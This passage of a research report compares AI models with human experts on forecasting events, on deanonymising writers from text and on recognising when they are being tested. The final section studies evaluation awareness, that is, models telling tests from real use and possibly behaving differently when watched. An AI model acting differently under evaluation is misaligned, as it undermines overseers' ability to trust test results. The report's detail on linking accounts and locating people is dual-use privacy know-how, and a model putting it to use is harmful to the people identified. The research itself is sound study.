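log-odds of success = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three sums, and the forecaster fits the βs and α to models that have already attempted the task. Within a family of models, the sums rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so compute alone predicts poorly across families.

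Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. On four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, they could often predict where scores would rise sharply from models that did only slightly better than guessing. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well. They also accurately forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent, taking actions over many steps. But the agent test had only one or two held-out models on each benchmark, so luck could explain some of the success.

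This method predicts a score from other scores, so forecasting a date requires another step. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of doing this, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Some predicted the benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The others first predicted a measure of general ability, either Ruan's main sum or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, with large misses counting more.

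| Forecast from | Directly | Through Elo rating | Through Ruan's main sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step versions, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Few models were the best of their period, so the differences between methods are uncertain. Even the best method was typically off by 8 points, about as much as the straight line was for photographs.

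Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They predicted that models with simple tools would solve 54% of the problems and that models with the best public setup would solve 87%. The forecasts differ so much because one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had already scored 33% with simple tools and 62% with the best ones. A forecast that doesn't specify the setup could be years off even if its estimate of the pace of progress is right.

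Nobody has shown that a general ability score predicts performance on cue-integration tasks as well as it did on text tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's uneven gains on medical scans and street scenes are a reason to doubt that it does.

### ForecastBench, a live test

Forecasting world events has become a test case for predicting AI progress. ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It uses 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Half concern published statistics, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, and half come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

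The benchmark uses the Brier score, or squared error, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. The organisers adjust the scores for difficulty because forecasters do not all answer the same questions.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that in October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) gave an updated projection in January 2026.

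| Projection made | Gap | Expected date of parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.020 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 0.017 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |

The October projection gave June 2026 for the statistical questions and March 2026 for the platform questions, but November 2026 for both together. The combined date is probably later than either separate date because different models led on the two types of question.

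The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the measured one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to score better than the superforecasters on platform questions. If we accept this as parity, the centrally projected date was about four months too late, and the actual date fell well within the projection's interval.

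The systems that reached parity differed somewhat from those the projection had followed. Cassi's system searches for news, combines several models' answers and has another model review the reasoning, whereas the organisers' own runs in 2025 used simple prompts and no news. As with the photographs, a change in the kind of system probably helped AI reach parity earlier than projected.

Critics dispute that AI has already matched the superforecasters. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that comparing AI with two-year-old forecasts is not the same as testing it against people forecasting now. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' company and has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the comparison grows less reliable over time and plans to collect new human forecasts.

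Another complaint is that some models copied the market price. Models on the main leaderboard are given the current price for platform questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given and that none of the 527 on the benchmark had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so parity on these questions may show only that both are about as good as the market.

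In a separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems, and the organisers compare the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's score for each season, where zero means a tie and a negative score means that the professionals won.

| Season | AI team's score |
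|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to be meaningful, so the live contest supports the claim of parity between teams. As individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. The table also shows how a trend can mislead forecasters. Extending the first four seasons would have suggested a widening gap, but a year later it had almost gone. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further than Wilson and writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions. He puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised systems, compared with about two years in geolocation.

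Predicting events, like geolocation, means combining many weak pieces of evidence, such as polls, past frequencies and news reports. But this evidence already comes as words and numbers, so a model does not have to find it in a picture. ForecastBench is therefore more useful for learning how to project a date than for estimating how quickly machines learn to notice visual cues.

### Asking experts

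Experts can account for things that trend curves leave out, such as a promising method that nobody has tried at scale. The largest surveys of experts come from Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024) reports that in autumn 2023 they asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date from the previous year's survey. A forecast that changes so fast is a poor guide to the date, though the change shows that recent progress had surprised the researchers.

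The surveys also asked about individual tasks, which are easier to check. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of composing a Top 40 hit by 2028 and of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2029. Those dates have not arrived, but some other expert forecasts can already be checked. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was far too early. Before the October 2025 ForecastBench results, the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, but the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate of one or two years was much closer.

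The dates of other forecasts have passed without a clear result. In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that cheap hardware would match the human brain's computing power in the 2020s. Estimates of that power run from a trillion to more than a quintillion operations a second, a millionfold range, so the forecast may have come true long ago or may still be far off.

Knowing a field does not seem to help much in forecasting dates. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks, including AI, climate change and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

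### Starting from almost zero

A forecaster can learn very little from a score near zero about how far away the human level is. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

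If we treat the score as the share of tasks solved and start from 1%, the odds of success rose from 1:99 to more than 2:1 in eight months. That is a factor of over 200, or about one doubling a month. Nobody could have measured this pace in March. Suppose a model solves one task on a 200-task test, and its successor, six months later, solves two. The odds have doubled, but a difference of one task could easily be luck. A forecaster who assumed the odds would keep doubling every six months would expect the climb from 1% to 70% to take about four years.

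Epoch AI gave the same warning in 2023, when it found that steep rises are hard to predict from weak models alone. The results of Ruan and colleagues suggest that tracking related abilities that are already measurable could partly solve this problem. A model that scores 1% on one test may score 40% on an easier test of similar skills, where progress can be tracked. This helps only if the skills the two tests measure improve together.

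### What makes a forecast better

A continuous score makes slow progress visible. For photographs, the score can be the distance between the guessed and true locations. For multiple-choice questions, it can be the probability the model assigns to each option, including the wrong ones. The scale should extend at least as far as the best people's performance.

The test items and setup should stay the same from one model to the next. If the items have to change, some models should take both versions so that a forecaster can work out the conversion, as Costa did for METR's measure. Keeping a set of items private reduces the risk that later models have seen the answers. Reporting each model's score with simple tools and with the best available ones also helps, because the two scores can reach the human level years apart.

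Forecasting a date of passing also requires measuring the range of human scores on the same items. The back-test on YFCC26k could forecast a percentage but not a date of passing, because Haas and colleagues did not test people on those photographs. Scores for ordinary people, typical experts and the best experts would show how quickly a machine is crossing that range and whether it has reached the top.

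Finally, a forecaster needs results from several generations of models. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so there is no way to estimate its error from the fit. With more points, the forecaster can calculate an interval, which is often more useful than the central date. ForecastBench had a continuous score, a human baseline and more than two years of models, but in October 2025 its interval was still 25 months wide for an event expected in 13 months.

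## How well do models infer who and where people are from what they write?

Language models can often tell roughly where people live, and sometimes who they are, from a small amount of their writing. None of the main studies scored human experts on the same task, so it is unclear whether models outperform them. But models are much faster and cheaper than people, which matters because privacy often depends on how long it would take to find someone.

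### Cues in a text

Writers reveal who and where they are through dialect, topics, punctuation and mentions of local things. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum comment about a junction where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 identified the city as Melbourne, the main place where drivers make this kind of turn.

Usually no single cue is that strong. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of a report on a scientific paper. The writer claimed to be mainly a wellbeing researcher, made a specialist point about economic growth and happiness, and used British spelling with slightly foreign grammar. The model's explanation was that the specialist point left only a few candidates, and the spelling and grammar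 ruled out most of those. As with photographs, this explanation may not describe how the model reached the name.

Identifying a person takes more evidence than identifying their country. Suppose an anonymous writer is one of 89,000 people, all equally likely. Being 90% sure who it is requires cues that together multiply the odds for that person by about 800,000. That takes about 20 independent cues, each twice as likely to appear in that person's writing as in anyone else's. With 1,000 candidates, it takes about 13. Making the pool 89 times as large requires only about 50% more cues, so accuracy should fall slowly as the number of candidates grows.

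### Age, income and home town

Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models to infer eight facts about each writer. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income. It named the writer's location correctly 86% of the time, without any options to choose from.

Some of the comments stated these facts outright. To test inference without such statements, the researchers used a commercial tool to remove names, places, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the most obvious facts, but only from 78% to 64% on facts that took more reasoning. GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, so many of the remaining cues must have been indirect, such as regional slang.

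The researchers did almost the same task as the models when they labelled the profiles, which took them about 112 hours. This cannot show whether people or models were better, because the researchers' labels were used as the correct answers. If a labeller made a mistake and a model answered correctly, the model was marked wrong. The labellers could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for hard cases, while the models had only the text.

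GPT-4 seems to have done better than the labellers on some facts. The labellers could infer 51 facts only from the name of the forum, such as one devoted to Houston, and GPT-4 got many of these right without seeing the name. But it disagreed with the labellers on about 155 of the 1,066 facts they were fairly sure of. The study calls this "near-expert" performance, although the labellers were computer scientists, not trained profilers.

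Later systems infer more. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), a system built on GPT-4 inferred an average of 86 facts per Reddit user with at least 85% accuracy. *Truesight*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, says another team achieved superhuman results at predicting facts about authors from writing samples, but gives no figures.

### Finding a home from a week of tweets

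Anthropic tested whether models could work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from one week of their posts. The posts came from a public 2010 dataset that included each post's coordinates. Anthropic hid the coordinates and treated the place where a user posted most as their home. The table compares the models' median errors with their errors on photographs.

| Model | Home from tweets (km) | Place from a photograph (km) |
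|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.1 | 37.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.7 | 181 |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 | 385 |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.3 | 384 |
| Always guessing New York | 727 | – |

The models differ far less on tweets than on photographs. This may be because a week of posts often reveals the city but not the neighbourhood, so a better model can infer little more. Anthropic also suspects that its privacy rules limited the models. The models could search the web, but a monitor blocked any search that contained a user's pseudonym or copied a string of words from a post.

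The tweets had been public for so long that the models might have memorised them. To test this, Anthropic gave each model only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where they lived. The median errors were 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York for this group, so the models had evidently not memorised where these users lived.

At least one model reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something like a street, a named venue or a student hall. Anthropic attributes another 23 mostly to luck, since a model that guesses the centre of the right city will sometimes land near a user's home. The remaining 17 gave no such direct clue, but models could locate them from their dialect, slang, local events, sports teams, transit lines and radio stations.

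Those 17 users are the clearest cases of models combining cues, but they are only 1% of the sample. Models probably used weak cues to place many more people in the right city, but Anthropic broke down the reasons only for guesses within 1 km. A strong cue could also mislead models. One user's tribute to a grandmother included her surname, which led two models to guess the family's area, 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

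This test shows that models can find the right city for a typical user in this collection. No people attempted it, so it doesn't show whether an expert on American dialects would have come closer.

### Naming the author

Desai and colleagues asked models to name the author of a single text, with no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. Their largest set contained 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. The reviews had never been public. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%. The table shows how Fable 5.2's accuracy varied with the text, the author and the list of candidates.

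| Texts | Right author |
|---|---|
| Conference reviews, no list of candidates | 55% |
| Conference reviews, list of 3,672 candidates | 76% |
| Stories under 500 words | 14% |
| Stories over 4,000 words | 43% |
| Reddit comments, author inactive in that forum for a year | 2% |
| Reddit comments, author with over 500 posts there in a year | 69% |

The list of candidates helped even more than the table suggests, because some reviewers had kept their names off it, which limited the highest possible score to 84%. The effect of length is less certain, because each of the two groups of stories had only about 30 texts and the longer stories may have come from better-known authors. But in *AuthBench* (2026), which tests how well systems find other texts by the same author, the best score also rose with length, from 0.19 for short documents to 0.54 for the longest.

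With fewer candidates, even older models did well. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method that used Llama 3 70B to choose among ten authors of film reviews or blogs and was right about 85% of the time. Another method identified who wrote a piece of computer code about two thirds of the time, choosing among hundreds of programmers with one sample from each. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 43% with three candidates to 8% with 15, barely better than the 33% and 7% expected from guessing. Those models had only anonymous labels for the candidates and no samples of their writing, so the fall is weak evidence about their skill.

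The most important factor is the model's familiarity with the author's other work. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer. It named none of the reviewers it rated completely unfamiliar and 76% of those it rated most familiar. The journalist Kelsey Piper found the same limit in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished column, but it could not identify friends who had published little. Given one friend's messages from a group chat, it named two other members of the group. It had apparently inferred the right circle of people from the cues, much as o3 found the right kind of American suburb in the wrong state.

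Recognising an author is therefore a different skill from inferring where a stranger lives. Models have an advantage at recognising authors because they have read so many, just as a GeoGuessr player would have an advantage if they knew every country's bollards. Probably no one person knows the writing of 3,342 reviewers. A colleague might still recognise a close collaborator more reliably than Fable 5.2 does, but nobody has tested this.

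Much of the evidence about who wrote a text also comes from its subject rather than its style. Opus 5.5 was asked to suggest two people who work on the topic of each of 34 recent papers on language research. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given only keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it read the whole paper and was asked to name an author, it was right 76% of the time. Rewriting a text to disguise its style only partly hides who wrote it. After Gemini 4 Argon rewrote a set of private reviews, Opus 5.5 and Argon each named the right reviewer for about 15% of them, down from about 41%. On Reddit comments, rewriting lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy only from 17% to 10%.

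There are conflicting anecdotes about this skill, partly because models sometimes refuse to guess. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 recognised from 1,441 words of an unpublished romance novel and 1,132 words of science fiction. A little-known blogger reported a similar result in *Claude knows who you are*. A follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reported that the newly released Opus 4.8 refused far more often and never guessed right. Readers disagreed about whether it had lost the skill or was hiding it. In the larger study, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused to guess for fewer than 2% of texts, so refusals barely affected the results.

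The study also contains a rare comparison across generations of models, though on the easier task of telling whether a person or an AI model wrote a text and which of the two supplied the ideas. Random guessing gets both answers right 25% of the time. GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time in 2024, GPT-5.2 59% in 2025 and Fable 5.2 91% in 2026. There is no such series for naming human authors, but Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

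Forensic linguists, who compare disputed texts for courts, would be the natural experts to test models against. Their cases usually involve a few possible authors and little writing from each, so the ten-author test is closest to their work. No published study seems to have given linguists and models the same texts.

### Linking accounts

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the person behind an anonymous profile. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. A model with web access named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. These people were not trying to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most anonymous users.

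In a second test, Lermen and colleagues had a system match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, answering only when it was confident enough for 90% of its matches to be right. It found 68% of the people among 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% among 89,000. Extending the trend to a million accounts gives about 45%, though no one has tested this. The arithmetic of weak cues predicts this slow decline.

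A third test used only opinions about films. The researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and had the system match them. It correctly matched 3% of users when the two profiles had one film in common and 48% when they had ten or more, because a combination of opinions can be distinctive even if each one reveals almost nothing about who someone is.

These tests assumed that every person had a matching account in the pool. When most do not, even rare false matches can outnumber the true ones. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system would still find at least 9% of matchable users with 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a match. That would require no more than about one false match per million searches without a match, and they ran only 5,000 such searches. Even if none of those produced a false match, the true error rate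 could still be six in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 searches would produce about six false matches and, on average, 0.09 true ones.

To avoid using real people, Anthropic generated social media posts for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and what role each person played. Mythos Preview was best at linking accounts. Kimi K3 was about as good on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the characters hid their identities better. The posts were repetitive and sounded artificial, so Anthropic treats the results as a comparison between models, not a measure of what they could do with real accounts.

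### The cost of an investigator's time

Anthropic argues that the cost of tracking people protects them more than secrecy does. Much of the information needed to find them is already public or for sale, but searching and connecting it takes skilled work. Lermen and colleagues similarly think that their system uses the same clues as a good investigator and that the main change is the price.

| Study | Model | Person | Basis of the human figure |
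|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | About 3 seconds a profile | About 13 minutes | Time the labellers took |
| Anthropic | About 11 minutes a task | 2.5 hours just to read the posts | Estimate for 37,000 words |
| Lermen and colleagues | $1 to $4 a profile | Hours | Estimate |

Only the first comparison uses the time people actually spent, and they were slowed by also having to rate how hard and how certain each answer was. Still, the gaps are so wide that large errors in the estimates would not change the conclusion. If an investigator needed two hours per profile, 10,000 profiles would take about eleven years of full-time work. At the prices in the table, using a model would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

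Models can threaten privacy without being as accurate as experts, and the cost comparison does not show that they are. An organisation that could never afford to investigate 10,000 people may accept a method that misses half of them. However, mistakes limit the savings. If the method names 5,000 people and is right about 90% of them, it misidentifies 500, and an investigator must spend time finding those errors.

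## How well do models recognise that they are being tested?

When researchers ask them directly, the best models of 2026 can usually tell a test from real use, though they still make many mistakes. People did better than models in 2025, but nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with newer models.

This ability, called evaluation awareness, matters because developers test models to learn how they will behave in ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results are weaker evidence about ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

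### Cues that suggest a test

Suppose an AI agent has to sort a company's files. The folder holds six tidily named documents, one of which reveals that the company is hiding a deadly defect, and the task ends with a question that has one gradable answer. Each cue is only weak evidence of a test, because some real folders are tidy, some companies do hide defects, and users often ask questions with one right answer. Together, the cues make a test much more likely. Recognising a test therefore means inferring a hidden fact from weak cues, much like working out where a photograph was taken.

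The probability that a model is being tested also depends on how common tests are. If tests are rare, real use may still be more likely even when several cues suggest a test. A model cannot look up the true rate, so two models that read the cues equally well could reach different conclusions because they assume different rates.

Models also interpret the same cue differently. Li and colleagues describe a task from an office-work benchmark that asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and added, "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated that sentence as clear evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 reasoned, sensibly, that real work also gets reviewed, and wrongly classified the task as real.

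### People against the models of 2025

The comparison with humans comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources, including chats and agents at work. Nine models read the transcripts and answered questions about whether each came from a test. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team used the same five questions for every model, chosen from 28 for their performance and cost with GPT-4.1.

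The models read finished conversations, and the questions stated that some might be tests. Noticing a test in the middle of a task, without any hint, is probably harder. Li and colleagues therefore treat such scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83 (a d′ of about 1.35), and people reached 0.92 (about 2.0). A judge who combines independent cues of equal strength would need a little more than twice as many cues to close that gap. Models did better on agent transcripts, where the top AUC was 0.95, perhaps because a long task contains more cues than a short chat.

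People had only a small lead on chats alone. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 scores for people and two of the models, and adds scores for 37 open-weights models tested on 500 of the chats. The table includes the best of these, Qwen3-14B.

| Judge | AUC on chats | Chats labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 75% |
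| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.79 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.71 | 66% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled a higher share of chats correctly than the people did, by two percentage points, though its AUC was lower. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The share labelled correctly also depends partly on how cautious the labeller is about calling a chat a test, as with doctors who read scans.

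It is unclear how expert the people were. Needham and colleagues describe their human baseline as simple, and Nayan and colleagues call the people annotators but don't describe their training. Nobody ranks people at this task as GeoGuessr ranks its players. The natural experts would be researchers who write tests for AI models and have also read thousands of real conversations, and they might well score higher. The 2025 result therefore shows that models had not outperformed these particular people, but not how well the best people could do.

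### The models of 2026

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, ten of them newer than the 2025 study. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They wrote 20 questions, used a fifth of the transcripts to find which combination of up to five worked best for each model, and gave the model that combination. The table shows the oldest and the best model from each of three developers.

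| Developer | Oldest model tested | AUC | Best model tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |

All three developers' models improved within about a year. Part of Anthropic's gain comes from comparing a small model with a large one, but Google's two models belong to the same class. Four open-weights models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

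Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, slightly below the people's 0.92, but no people judged the new transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro took both tests and scored 0.83 on the old set and 0.76 on the new one, even though Li and colleagues had chosen questions to suit it. The new set therefore seems harder, at least for that model. If it were harder by the same amount for everyone, Opus 4.6 would be about level with the people tested in 2025. But one model's drop is weak evidence for that, and GPT-4.1's results do not clearly confirm it. GPT-4.1 scored 0.76 on the old chats and 0.78 on the full new set, which includes agents as well as chats. The study did not include Mythos 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

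Some of the models' success may also come from a cue unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions with replies from different models. All six found the sessions more realistic when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. The identity of the replying model accounted for 11% of the variation in the answers, though it should not have mattered because every session was real. If the real conversations in a collection come mostly from one model, a judge can score well by recognising that model's style. The style is then a cue like the Street View car in geolocation.

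### Does the ability grow with model size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) claim that larger models are better at recognising tests. They used a probe, a simple measurement of a model's internal activity, rather than asking the models questions. They averaged the activity over prompts that suggested a test, did the same for prompts that suggested real use, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction along which the two kinds of prompt differ, and a new prompt's position along it is its score. Across 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters (adjustable values), larger models separated the two kinds of prompt better, following a power law.

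The study left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that they might have seen the test questions in training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included them and found no smooth growth and no sign that they had memorised the questions. The table shows some of its results for the probe and for asking the models directly, where guessing would get 50% right.

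| Model | Parameters | AUC of the probe | Right when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |

In the Gemma family, the ability shrank as the models grew. The smallest Llama model had the strongest internal signal but answered no better than chance, so information inside a model does not always reach its answers. (It also gave a usable answer only 60% of the time.)

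Nayan and colleagues found that models' answers improved slowly with size. On the 2025 chats, the AUC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a model would need roughly 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B to match the people. Training made more difference than size. Teaching a model to follow instructions raised its AUC by between 0.05 and 0.17, while letting it reason before answering did not reliably improve it.

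Growth from one generation to the next is therefore better supported than growth with size alone. A forecaster who extended the 2025 power law would be relying on a pattern that failed when researchers tested more models within each family.

### Recognising tests or suspecting everything

The claim that a model "knows it is being tested" can mean four things: it can tell tests from real use when asked, it mentions testing without being asked, it tends to answer "test" regardless of the evidence, or it behaves differently because it believes it is being tested.

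An invented example shows how easily a lean towards "test" can pass for skill. Two models each read 500 tests and 500 real conversations, and each flags 450 of the tests. Model A also flags 150 of the real conversations, while Model B flags 450 of them. Each model's d′ follows from these shares, as it did for readers of medical scans. With z again as the distance along the bell curve, its bias is

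bias = −½ × [z(share of tests flagged) + z(share of real use flagged)]

A bias of zero means no lean, and a negative bias means a lean towards "test".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests flagged | 90% | 90% |
| Real conversations flagged | 30% | 90% |
| d′ | 1.8 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Bias | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 50% |

Model B cannot tell tests from real conversations. The two models would still score equally well if they were given only tests. With 900 tests and 100 real conversations, Model A would get 88% right and Model B 82%, so the share of correct answers would hide most of the difference between them.

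Real models show some of Model B's fault. Three leading models in the study by Li and colleagues answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average for a range of benchmarks, but in the experiment with real coding sessions, about half of the models' answers were also "test". We cannot combine the two figures into a d′ because they come from different questions and transcripts, but they show why the rate of "test" answers on benchmarks means little without the rate on real sessions.

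How the question is worded can completely change a model's answer. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 tasks from a benchmark of software bugs. It chose the benchmark every time when asked whether the tasks came from a benchmark or from real use, but never chose measurement when asked whether the motive was to get something done or to measure the model. Both answers are defensible, since the bugs came from real software.

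Some models judge whether they are being tested almost entirely by the format of the question. Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell from 0.68 on ordinary chats to 0.51 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.64 to 0.49. Both models recognised over 90% of the tests in benchmark format, but identified almost none of the real requests in that format as real. They had learned a shortcut, like a network that diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital's mark on an X-ray. Nobody has published the same check for the strongest commercial models.

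### What models say without being asked

In autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew attention to models' unprompted remarks about being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The table gives some published rates for such remarks. The first two come from Li and colleagues' summary of earlier work, and the third from the evaluation group Apollo Research, as reported by Forkast.

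| Model | Share with signs of evaluation awareness | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to a third | Tests for scheming |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20%, rising to 80% during training | Anthropic's tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | Apollo's samples at high reasoning effort |

These figures do not form a trend, because the tests differed and models remark on obvious tests more often than on subtle ones. The definitions differ too. OpenAI tracks "metagaming", which includes any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, so its rates may not match a count of remarks about tests.

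*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's November 2026 *GPT-6.2 System Card* described more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. The number of remarks alone doesn't show whether the model recognises tests better, suspects them more readily or mentions its suspicions more often.

A model's failure to mention a test is even harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models gave no sign of suspecting a test in more than 93.9% of samples, although probes could distinguish tests from real use by reading the internal activations of every model studied. The tests came from benchmarks and the real prompts from chats, so the probes may have detected differences in format. Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according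 to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

Models can also differ in how often they mention being tested without differing much in how well they recognise tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but that both could tell tests from real use when asked. Counting only the mentions might have made the newer model seem less aware.

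### Acting on the belief

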